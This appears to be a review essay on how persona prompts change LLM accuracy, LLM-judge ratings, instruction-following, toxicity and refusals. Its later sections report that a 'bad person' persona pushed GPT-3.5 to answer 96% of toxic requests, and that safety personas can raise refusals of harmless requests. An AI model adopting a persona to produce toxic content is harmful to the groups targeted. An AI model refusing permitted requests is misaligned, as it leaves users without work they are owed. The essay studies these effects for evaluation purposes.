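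In 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, even the worst irrelevant persona did significantly better than no persona. Picking the lowest score could not produce this gain. On those tasks, any extra sentence before the question seems to have helped, whether it gave the model a name or a favourite colour. An expert persona would bring the same benefit, which researchers might mistake for an effect of expertise. Comparing the expert persona with an irrelevant one, as well as with no persona, would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of adding a sentence.

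Larger models were no more robust than small ones. The researchers also tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers, and having them answer without a persona first and then revise the answer in character. These measures made the smaller models worse but improved robustness in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters. However, a model that starts from its own earlier answer will naturally change fewer answers, and revising also weakened the effects of relevant details such as education.

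### The same personas in different models

Expert personas improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers but had no effect on those of the other models in the same study. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) found that similar personas improved one model's answers and worsened another's. They asked three models to label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and gave each model 21 personas, each with a single attribute, such as "Muslim", "15-year-old" or "not lonely". They scored the answers by their distance from the label that most human annotators had chosen, so calling a normal post offensive is an error of one step and calling it hate speech is an error of two.

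Eleven of the 21 personas significantly improved Mistral-Medium's labels, while 16 significantly worsened Qwen3-32B's. GPT-OSS-120B changed least.

The baselines explain some of this. With no persona, Mistral-Medium was off by 0.72 steps on average and Qwen3-32B by 0.59. All three models overestimated how offensive the posts were. Because 301 of the 500 posts were normal, a program that labelled every post "normal" would be off by only 0.65 steps, less than Mistral-Medium's baseline error. Anything that made Mistral-Medium rate posts as less offensive was therefore likely to improve its score. The best persona, an atheist, reduced its error to 0.55. Qwen3-32B started with a smaller error, so the same shift had less room to improve its score.

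The personas did not make Mistral-Medium better at identifying the offensive words in a post, which also suggests that they changed its threshold more than its understanding. On two less sensitive tasks, common sense and the sentiment of film reviews, personas did not significantly help any model, and Qwen3-32B sometimes did significantly worse with them.

The 11 improvements share the same posts and the same baseline, so they are not 11 separate findings. The prompts also differed slightly between models. Mistral-Medium had no built-in format for its reasoning, so Yang and colleagues asked for the reasoning in an extra field of the answer. That reasoning was around 50 or 60 words long for several of the personas, compared with more than 300 for Qwen3-32B. The results did reverse between these two set-ups, but the format may be part of the reason, as well as the model. Whatever the cause,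 researchers who tested only one model would have recommended personas for this task if it was Mistral-Medium and warned against them if it was Qwen3-32B.

### Predicting an effect from another model or wording

Even if persona effects differ between models, measuring them in one model might help predict them in another. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 57 persona attributes, including age, risk tolerance and religious belief, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their study is the most detailed evidence on how far any persona effect carries over between models, but it doesn't show whether a gain in accuracy would, because it covered opinions, decisions and social judgments, which have no correct answers.

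Each question had two options, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each option and took the logarithm of their ratio, called the log odds. The effect of an attribute is the change in log odds when one value replaces another, such as high risk tolerance instead of low. An effect of 1 raises the chance of choosing A from 50% to 73%.

They had two versions of each model, one from before it learned to follow instructions and one from after. This training tends to multiply persona effects. If x is an effect before training and y the same effect afterwards, the simplest prediction uses one multiplier for everything:

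predicted y = g × x

A more detailed prediction uses a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question. In the OLMo-3 model, for instance, the first stage of training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effects of gender. The researchers worked out the multipliers on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. They scored each prediction by

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects)

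so that 100% is a perfect prediction and 0% is no better than predicting that personas do nothing.

To test whether knowing which attributes training had strengthened in one model helps predict effects in another, they took the first model's separate multipliers, adjusted their overall strength to fit the second model, and predicted the second model's effects. Seven pairs of models allow 42 such transfers. In 40 of them, the transferred multipliers gave worse predictions than the single multiplier, significantly so in 29, and they never gave significantly better ones.

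The 40 failures were mostly small. The single multiplier scored between 62% and 79%, and the borrowed pattern typically scored about 2 percentage points lower. When the researchers let the prediction fall back on a single multiplier, the losses disappeared, but the median benefit of borrowing was only 0.03 points. The 42 transfers also overlap, because they come from seven pairs of models that all answered the same questions.

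In a simpler test, the researchers took the persona effects measured in one trained model, rescaled them once, and used them to predict the effects in another. The predictions accounted for a median of 47% of the squared effect. Personas therefore pushed different models in broadly similar directions, but about half of the squared effect was specific to the model. The best match, at 70%, was between Llama-3.1 and Tülu, which were trained from the same starting model.

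Rewording the prompt within one model changed the effects less. The original prompt gave a persona and a situation and asked, "Which option would you choose?" The new prompt described a respondent in the third person and asked which option that respondent would choose. The table shows how well the effects measured with the original wording predicted those measured with the new wording.

| Model | Old effects, unchanged | Rescaled once | Rescaled separately for each attribute and type of question |
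|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| OLMo-3 | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Qwen3 | 28% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Tülu | 81% | 82% | 84% |

In Qwen3, the new wording mainly changed the overall strength of the effects, so a single multiplier corrected most of the loss. In the other models, the loss came mostly from differences between attributes and questions. Even with the same model, attributes and questions, the best predictions left 16% to 25% unexplained. Changing only the sample answers before the question usually mattered less, and patterns learned with one country in the prompt remained useful with another.

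Results from two wordings can look more alike than they are. After a change to both the wording and the sample answers, the old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 when the calculation included their shared average, but only 0.15 to 0.63 when it was removed. The first correlations were high because most attributes became stronger under both wordings, even though the wordings differed in which attributes they strengthened more than others.

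### One added sentence

Rewording can also reverse a conclusion. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) tried to reproduce a published survey in which 829 Black adults in the United States rated advertisements for a clinical trial. The advertisements had four themes, including contributing to science and lowering blood pressure. In the original survey, the blood-pressure theme did relatively worse both among people who trusted the healthcare system and among those who distrusted it than among those in between. This gave six negative coefficients, one for each of three questions at each extreme of trust.

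Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer as 6,632 personas, each with a list of demographic details and a sentence about trust in medical institutions. Five of the six simulated coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. Harry and Feng then added one sentence about the advertisement's theme, such as "This ad emphasizes contributing to scientific research," although the advertisement already made its theme clear. With the extra sentence, none of the six signs matched.

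The published averages show how this happened. Each coefficient compares the effect of trust on two themes. For the appeal of the advertisement, on a scale from 1 to 5, the comparison between trusting and neutral personas is

(blood pressure, trusting − blood pressure, neutral) − (science, trusting − science, neutral)

| Prompt | Blood pressure, trusting | Blood pressure, neutral | Science, trusting | Science, neutral | Result |
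|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 3.92 | 3.08 | 4.05 | 3.09 | −0.12 |
| With the sentence | 3.95 | 3.17 | 4.10 | 3.49 | +0.17 |

Three of the four averages hardly changed. The fourth rose by 0.4, which raised all six coefficients because they use neutral personas and the science theme as their reference point. If that average had stayed at 3.09, the result in the second row would have been −0.23. Harry and Feng did not test why the sentence had this effect on one group.

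With more than 6,000 personas, chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal. The original agreement also weakened when Harry and Feng compared the blood-pressure theme with the other three themes combined. In that comparison, the version without the extra sentence matched only two or three of the six signs, about as many as guessing would. These are simulated opinions from a single model, so they are weak evidence of how often a sentence would reverse a gain in accuracy. But they show that a detail most papers would leave out of the methods section can change the sign of a result. Harry and Feng could test this detail by adding the sentence and running the whole study again, while defenders of priming research could only suggest hidden moderators of this kind.

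### Errors in reading the answers

Research on prompts in general has raised similar concerns. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites 2024 work by Sclar and colleagues, who found that formatting alone could produce large differences in accuracy and recommended reporting results for a range of plausible formats.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) concludes that the sensitivity reported in earlier work was largely an artefact of scoring. A new prompt can change how a model lays out its replies, and a scoring program may then misread them, as probably happened with Gemma 3 in the study by Khan and colleagues. The researchers scored replies to six sets of questions in two ways, with rigid rules for extracting the answer and with an LLM judge. Under the rigid rules, accuracy varied much more between prompts and was lower on average, which suggests that the rules were missing valid answers.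 Well-designed rules gave results about as stable as the judge's.

This objection is serious for the largest effects of names and colours. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used fixed text patterns to extract the answers, and a favourite colour seems more likely to change how a model formats its reply than to make it lose enough knowledge to score 30 points lower. Counting the replies that the patterns couldn't read under each persona would help settle this.

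Misread answers can't explain all of the sensitivity, however. Zhou and colleagues took probabilities directly from the models, so there were no replies to misread, and rewording still changed the effects. Harry and Feng required ratings in a fixed format that a program could check. Both studies concern opinions, on which a model may have no firm answer. Misread answers could account for a larger share of the sensitivity on factual questions.

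*Flaw or Artifact?* also supports its case with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that it scored with an LLM judge. Across 12 prompt templates, models kept roughly the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is best, but it is less relevant to personas, because the gaps between models are often much larger than the one or two points that a persona might add. A template could erase a persona's effect without changing the ranking.

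### Why one wording is a sample of one

A claim such as "expert personas improve accuracy" covers every reasonable way of writing an expert persona, as well as every question of a certain kind. An experimenter who tests one persona sentence on 2,000 questions has sampled many questions but only one wording.

Suppose the effects of different wordings average one point, with a standard deviation of one point. That is a modest spread. The four versions of the teacher prompt that Kong and colleagues tried on algebra problems differed by up to 6.7 points, though with 254 questions some of that difference was chance. Suppose also that two teams each write their own persona and test it on their own questions, and that 10% of answers change.

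| Design of each study | Chance that the two studies find effects with opposite signs |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 2,410 questions | 32% |
| 1 wording, unlimited questions | 27% |
| 10 wordings, 2,410 questions | 15% or less |

Adding questions barely reduces the disagreement, because the extra questions only measure the effect of one wording more precisely. Using ten wordings with the same questions reduces the disagreement by about half.

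The same limit applies to null results. Basil and colleagues varied the field of expertise but kept the phrase "world-class expert", so their results are strong evidence about that phrase and weaker evidence about other ways to describe an expert. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles, but nearly all were different identities in a few sentence patterns, rather than many descriptions of one expert. Testing six models from two companies is better than testing one, but it counts as fewer than six independent tests because models from the same company may share training data and methods.

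## Tasks and scoring methods that give opposite answers

Persona studies differ in their tasks and scoring methods as well as in wording and model. ExpertPrompting received high ratings from an LLM judge but did not significantly raise accuracy in its replication, and researchers who apply both measures to one set of personas have found similar conflicts.

### Lower accuracy and higher ratings

Hu and colleagues measured both outcomes in March 2026 while developing PRISM, a method that trains a model to answer as it would with an expert persona, but only on requests where the persona helps. To find out where personas help, they first tested 12 personas on six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

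They measured accuracy on all 14,042 questions in MMLU. It fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a minimal one, such as "You are a STEM expert", and to 66.3% with a long one. These figures seem to come from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, rather than an average of all six, because its baseline in the detailed results is 71.7%. With so many questions, the standard error of the difference is about half a percentage point even without pairing the answers by question, so chance can't explain the drop.

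The test of quality was MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated every reply from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the average rating in five categories, including by 0.65 in extraction (finding information in a text) and 0.60 in science. They lowered it by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in mathematics.

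In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B had to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. With no persona, it wrote a short, plain request, which the judge rated 7. With a professional writer persona, it added a subject line and listed three aspects to comment on, and the rating rose to 9. Many people would prefer the second email, but scoring against an answer key could not distinguish the two. In another example, Mistral-7B solved a dice problem correctly with no persona. With a mathematician persona, it miscounted the possible outcomes, and its rating dropped from 9 to 1.5.

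Each category has only ten questions, so the category results are fragile. One mistake lowers the mathematics average by 0.75, more than the reported gain in extraction or loss in coding. In the detailed results, Qwen2.5-7B gains 0.20 in extraction instead of 0.65 and loses 0.85 in humanities instead of 0.20.

Hu and colleagues published full results for five of the models. The table compares the baseline with the persona that matched each subject.

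| Model | Average rating, baseline | Average rating, expert | MMLU accuracy, baseline (%) | MMLU accuracy, expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 68.4 | 46.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 59.8 | 58.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 6.51 | 6.73 | 53.1 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.78 | 6.73 | 52.6 | 34.4 |

Accuracy fell in all five models. The average rating rose in two, hardly changed in two and fell steeply in Mistral-7B.

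### An explanation from how models are trained

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a huge collection. Later, in instruction tuning, it learns to follow requests and adopt a suitable format and tone. Hu and colleagues argue that a persona strengthens behaviour learned in instruction tuning but interferes with the recall of pretrained knowledge. They suggest that it does this by putting the model into an instruction-following mode.

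The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this account fairly well. With expert personas, its ratings rose by 1.65 in extraction and 1.08 in roleplay, but fell by 1.15 in coding and slightly in mathematics and humanities. This account would also explain why longer personas reduced accuracy more, and why a safety persona made some models refuse more harmful requests.

Mistral-7B's ratings fell in all eight categories, including writing and roleplay, where the account predicts gains. Its baseline was also surprisingly high given that it had the lowest MMLU score of the three ordinary models, so something other than the persona may have contributed to the fall. Hu and colleagues count reasoning without worked examples among the abilities that come from pretraining, but when ratings for reasoning rose, they attributed the gain to structured formatting, which comes from tuning. Their explanation is hard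 to refute if they can reclassify a task after seeing the result.

In the detailed accuracy results, Qwen2.5-7B scores the same with the matching expert persona as without it in science (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%). Its overall drop in accuracy comes entirely from social science and a group of miscellaneous subjects, for which Hu and colleagues had no matching expert and used a "helpful assistant" persona. In the text, however, they report drops in all four groups, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the personas. If the detailed results are right, this model's drop doesn't measure the effect of an expert persona.

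The same "helpful" persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in social science from 77.3% to 21.8%, worse than guessing, but only from 74.2% to 68.0% in the miscellaneous subjects. Poorer recall is unlikely to explain such an uneven drop. In this test, a program chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, so the model did not write an answer. A prompt that made the model favour one letter would produce a score near 22% even if the model still knew the answers.

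Hu and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. They could have given the same personas to each model before and after instruction tuning, as Zhou and colleagues did in their study of opinions. If the explanation is right, personas should lower accuracy much less before tuning. They could also have put irrelevant text as long as the personas before the questions. Such text might lower accuracy too, since most of the 12 personas were unrelated to the subject. Across all 12, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to an average of 49.1%, almost as far as it fell with the matching ones.

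A loss of accuracy is compatible with the null results, since Zheng and colleagues' result does not rule out harm and Basil and colleagues did find some losses. The size of the loss is harder to reconcile with other findings, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and found that expert personas seldom did significant harm. They scored the answers that models wrote out instead of comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, which may account for much of the difference. A loss of two or three points in small models is plausible, but the losses of around 20 points probably result more from the scoring than from the personas.

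### Greater depth, less clarity

A persona can both help and harm the same answers, even when a single judge rates them. Xiao and colleagues (May 2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six scales, without being told which prompt had produced it. In the best persona condition, a search program shortlisted suitable roles for each question and another model picked one. That condition averaged 4.382, against 4.390 for the baseline, which was not a significant difference.

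| Scale | Baseline | Best persona condition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as rated by the judge | 4.054 | 4.005 | −0.049 |
| Expertise depth | 3.638 | 3.923 | +0.285 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.780 | +0.031 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 | +0.116 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 | −0.346 |
| Up-to-date correctness | 3.952 | 3.911 | −0.041 |

The six changes add up to −0.004, so an average that weights them equally shows almost nothing. But the equal weights are themselves a choice. If wᵢ is the weight on scale i, Δᵢ is the change on that scale and the weights add up to 1, then

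overall change = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w₆Δ₆

Counting depth twice turns the result into a gain of 0.04, and counting clarity twice turns it into a loss of 0.05. A specialist who wants detail and a beginner who wants a plain explanation could reasonably choose different weights.

The average also depends on the mix of questions. On the 850 questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the persona condition scored 4.403 and the baseline 4.376. On the 284 that asked for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, the baseline led by 4.435 to 4.319. The overall averages were nearly tied because three-quarters of the questions asked for advice. With equal numbers of each kind, the baseline would lead by about 0.04. The persona condition would score higher overall only if more than about 81% of the questions asked for advice.

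Xiao and colleagues wrote the role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so the higher ratings for depth partly reflect the model following that instruction. A plain prompt such as "You are an expert economist" had milder effects, raising depth to 3.823 and lowering clarity to 4.716. Nobody checked the ratings against those of human readers, and the study used only one answering model and one judge, so the results may not hold for other pairs.

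### Instructions that a program can check

The most recent study, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), scored replies in two ways. The researchers took real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions carried the same extra instructions, such as to write exactly eight sentences, use no commas or end with a given phrase. A program checked whether each reply followed all of these instructions. Qwen3.5-397B, acting as a judge, rated the expert depth of the content using a checklist of yes-or-no questions, converted to a score from 1 to 5.

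| Model | All instructions obeyed, baseline (%) | With persona (%) | Change in rated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4 | 58.3 | +0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9 | 58.0 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4 | 60.1 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.0 | 58.9 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5 | 55.6 | +0.96 |

Three smaller Qwen3.5 models showed the same pattern as the largest. Compliance fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, while rated depth rose clearly in six. The personas reduced compliance most with rules about content, such as required words and length limits, and less with rules about titles and sections.

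This fits poorly with the explanation from training, because instruction tuning teaches models to follow explicit instructions, and Hu and colleagues list adherence to a format among the behaviours that personas improve. But Hu and colleagues relied on a judge's impression of the format, while Ji and colleagues counted violations. A well-organised, professional answer can impress a judge even if it has nine sentences when the user asked for eight.

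### What LLM judges reward

The extra length of ExpertPrompting's answers may have led GPT-4 to rate them higher, and Hu and colleagues ran into the same problem. When Mistral-7B scored its own answers one at a time, it scored the mathematician persona's answers higher in 68% of comparisons, although Qwen3-32B's ratings showed that the persona made Mistral-7B's mathematics much worse. Hu and colleagues then showed the model both answers together, in both orders. This removes the effect of any preference for whichever answer comes first, but not of any preference for the longer answer.

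Studies disagree about how much judges favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) paired answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. This is a better test of length bias, because ordinary answers of different lengths also differ in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, by 40 percentage points, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. Because judges differ this much, a researcher has to test the particular one in use.

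In Ji and colleagues' study, length accounted for a good part of the benefit. Across the four Qwen models, personas raised rated depth by 0.97 overall, but by only 0.46 when the paired answers were similar in length. The larger figure is still a fair measure of the persona's total effect on the rating, because the persona causes the extra length.

Professional presentation can also influence a judge. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers formatted with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that labelling an answer as an expert's shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points, compared with 7 points for labelling it as human. A persona adds no such label, but opening an answer with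 "As a cardiologist" is similar. People are less likely to be misled by a professional style if they know the subject and read closely. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish legal examiners marked judgments written by AI models and warned that such work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another model's marks for the same exam differed substantially from theirs.

Judges may do more harm by missing changes of substance than by rewarding tone. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited either the style or the substance of scientific claims. Seven judges kept the same verdict about 95% of the time when only the style changed. But they changed their verdict only 32% of the time when the claim itself changed, for instance from "may improve performance" in one river basin to improving it in all basins. The judges were worst at noticing that a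 claim had become more certain, so they may well miss it when an expert persona makes a model drop its hedges.

Ratings of correctness are especially unreliable. Ji and colleagues had four models judge the same 200 pairs of answers, and personas raised the depth ratings from all four. Personas also slightly raised the correctness ratings from Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.5 Flash (by 0.08 and 0.02), but lowered those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 (by 0.07 and 0.15). *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 19 judges and 87 qualities. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 86% of the individual qualities, but on only 64% of comparisons of factual accuracy.

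### Checking ratings against correct answers

The best check is to use questions with known answers, let the model write freely, and score each reply twice, once with the judge and once against the answer key. Any bias then shows up in the pairs where only one reply is correct. In the invented example below, a judge compares 1,000 pairs.

| Which reply is correct | Pairs | Judge prefers the persona's reply |
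|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 455 (65%) |
| Neither | 180 | 117 (65%) |
| Only the persona's | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Only the baseline's | 60 | 21 (35%) |

Accuracy is 76% under both prompts, yet the persona wins 650 of the 1,000 comparisons. When only one reply is correct, the judge picks it 80% of the time, which sounds respectable. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge that Xiao and colleagues used, picked the correct answer 83% of the time when Norman and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with one objectively correct answer. But the invented judge's mistakes mostly favour the persona:

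bias = judge's accuracy when only the persona is right − judge's accuracy when only the baseline is right

The difference here is 95% − 65%, or 30 points. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias the same way, by comparing a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer and when it is shorter.

Researchers can also create difficult cases for a judge. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a model adds invented citations and academic jargon to wrong answers without changing their claims, and makes correct answers sound casual and hesitant. A judge that can't identify the correct answer after these rewrites should not be used to rate expert personas.

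When replies vary too much for a program to score, a judge can score them if it is given the correct answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses GPT-4o as the judge and gives it both the right answer and a known wrong one. Two of the researchers marked 235 replies, and GPT-4o agreed with them 90% and 86% of the time. For advice with no agreed answer, such as much of what Xiao and colleagues tested, an expert in the field has to check the claims in each reply without knowing which prompt produced it.

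## Persona effects on refusals and harmful output

Researchers have found in several models that a persona describing bad behaviour can change a model's output far more than an expert persona changes its accuracy. But safety results are harder to interpret than accuracy results, because a persona that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse more harmless ones.

### "A bad person" in 2023

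In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (March 2023) assigned 90 personas to GPT-3.5, including 69 historical figures and some simple descriptions such as "a good person". The system message told the model to speak exactly like the persona. The researchers then asked it to say something bad about each of more than 100 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. Perspective API, an automated scoring service, rated the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured how often the model answered at all when asked for something toxic.

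| Persona | Toxicity score | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

Toxicity was almost six times as high with the "bad person" persona as with no persona. Most of the historical figures fell in between, with average toxicity of 0.40 for dictators and 0.15 for businesspeople.

This effect is huge but not surprising. The system message told the model to talk like a bad person, and the user asked for something bad, so the model only had to follow instructions. An expert persona has to get a model to use knowledge it would otherwise fail to use, which is much harder to do with one sentence.

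The "normal person" persona nearly tripled the share of requests that GPT-3.5 answered, but toxicity hardly rose. The model may have answered more often because its refusals usually included a phrase like "as an AI language model", which would be out of character for a normal person. Refusals and toxicity can change separately, so a study that measures only one of them may miss a persona's effect on the other.

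The scoring probably exaggerated the differences. Deshpande and colleagues sampled five answers for each persona and subject, and reported the highest score. That score reflects the worst answer rather than a typical one, and it is likely to be higher for a persona that refuses less, because more of the five samples are real answers. If the response rates in the table applied to these requests too, the model would give about five real answers out of five as a bad person, but fewer than one on average with no persona.

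### The same personas in four Chinese models

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) translated most of these personas into Chinese and tried them on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They used six requests, ranging from "Say something good about" to "Say something toxic about", and 240 social groups. They collected three answers for each combination, more than 1.4 million texts in total. They used the same scoring service and again kept the highest score, but this time left out refusals.

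Negative personas such as "a hateful person" raised toxicity in all four models, while "a good person" left it about the same. The direction of the 2023 result therefore held when a different team tested other models in a different language. In social priming, none of the 52 independent replications reproduced the original effect.

The size of the effect is another matter. Liu and colleagues divided the toxicity score with a persona by the score for the same request and social group without one:

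r = toxicity with persona / toxicity without persona

They also estimated how many points each type of persona added to the score. The two measures rank the models differently.

| Model | Median ratio, for a strongly negative persona | Average points added, by type of persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | Over 40 ("dreadful") | 0.21 to 0.22 (simple descriptions, male athletes) |
| DeepSeek | Over 10 ("nasty") | Almost 0.40 (early dictators) |
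| Qwen | 9.4 ("hateful") | 0.145 (simple descriptions) |
| Hunyuan | About 1 to 1.3 ("horrible") | 0.075 (simple descriptions) |

Ernie has by far the largest ratio because its toxicity without a persona was close to zero. In an invented example, a rise from 0.005 to 0.2 is 40-fold, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.45 is only ninefold but about twice as large in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues point out this problem. A headline saying that personas make Chinese models 40 times as toxic would be based on the model that was least toxic without a persona.

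The effect on refusals differed between models. Compared with no persona, the good, normal and negative descriptions all reduced refusals in Qwen and Ernie, and all increased them in DeepSeek. In Hunyuan, the good and normal descriptions reduced refusals and the negative ones increased them. With negative descriptions, DeepSeek refused more often, but its answers were much more toxic. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek and counted only refusals would have concluded that the negative persona made the model safer.

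Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in a second paper called *Persona Non Grata*, found that the ranking of personas from safest to most dangerous also depends on how the experimenter imposes the persona.

### A persona that increases refusals

Personas can also make a model more cautious. In their work on PRISM, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a "safety monitor" persona, and its refusals on 79 JailbreakBench prompts rose from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 3 to 33 percentage points.

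The baseline was also the lower of two, since the model refused 53.2% of the prompts with an empty system prompt and 55.7% with its default one. On two larger sets of harmful requests, the safety persona had much less effect, raising refusals from 62.0% to 66.8% and from 63.2% to 65.6%. Llama-3.1-8B improved on all three sets, by 5 to 13 points. Mistral-7B refused as many JailbreakBench prompts with the persona as without it.

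The persona's content seems to matter. Averaged over all 12 of the study's personas, including the mathematician and the storyteller, Qwen2.5-7B refused about as often as it did with no persona (59.4% against 60.3%). This is better evidence for an effect of the persona's content than most accuracy studies have, because in those studies an unrelated role often did as well as the expert.

Two reasoning models refused almost nothing with any persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that had erased the models' safety behaviour. That may be right, but they also cut off every reply after 256 tokens. A reasoning model can easily use that many before it gets to its answer, so they could have missed refusals.

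The longest version of the safety monitor persona tells the model to avoid "unnecessary refusals for benign requests", but nobody checked whether the model did so. All three test sets consist of harmful requests or requests that someone had flagged as potentially harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Refusing more and discriminating better

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates two reasons why a model might refuse harmful requests more often. It may have become better at distinguishing them from harmless ones, or it may just have become more likely to refuse any request.

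Signal detection theory can describe refusals as if the model scored every request for how dangerous it looks and refused any that scored above some cutoff. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so any cutoff produces some mistakes. The theory assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same width. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres.

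Researchers can't see the scores, but they can calculate both quantities from two refusal rates. H, the hit rate, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses. FA, the false alarm rate, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre, and z(0.85) is 1.04 because 85% of it lies below a point 1.04 standard deviations above the centre. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

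Suppose a model refuses 70% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones. With a persona, it refuses 85% and 15%.

Without persona: d′ = 0.52 − (−1.64) = 2.17, and c = −½(0.52 − 1.64) = 0.56

With persona: d′ = 1.04 − (−1.04) = 2.07, and c = −½(1.04 − 1.04) = 0

Refusals of unsafe requests rose by 15 points, but d′ (calculated from unrounded z values) fell slightly. The model had lowered its cutoff for refusing and was no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. On a benchmark of only unsafe requests, the change would look like a clear success.

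| Result with the persona | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| More refusals of both kinds | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| Lower cutoff, same discriminability | 85% | 13% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| Better discriminability | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |

A lower cutoff may still be worthwhile if the harm from a bad answer is serious enough. The rarer unsafe requests are, the more safe requests it blocks for each additional unsafe one. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are unsafe, the persona in the example blocks an additional 15 unsafe requests and an additional 990 safe ones.

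By the same arithmetic, the JailbreakBench result is weak evidence about discriminability. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B had refused 5% of comparable safe requests without the safety persona and just 12% with it. Then d′ would be the same in both conditions, and the whole 17.7-point gain would come from a lower cutoff.

### Safety instructions in 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured both quantities in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague prompts ("Be safety-first when responding"), explicit ones, and explicit ones that also covered uncertain cases. They gave ten models with downloadable weights the same 850 requests, of which 600 were unsafe and 250 were safe, though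 some of the safe ones sounded dangerous.

The prompts mainly moved the criterion, which averaged 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with those that favoured refusing. All 13 models had a lower criterion with the prompts that favoured refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in this study, that shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

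Gupta and Tanwisuth report the size of each effect as a partial η², which compares the variation associated with the prompt family with the variation that remains unexplained:

partial η² = variation from prompt family / (variation from prompt family + unexplained variation)

It was .286 for the criterion and .080 for discriminability. Two checks on smaller groups of models or requests showed the same pattern.

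| Models and requests | Partial η², criterion | Partial η², discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | .286 | .080 |
| 10 models, 850 requests each | .360 | .063 |
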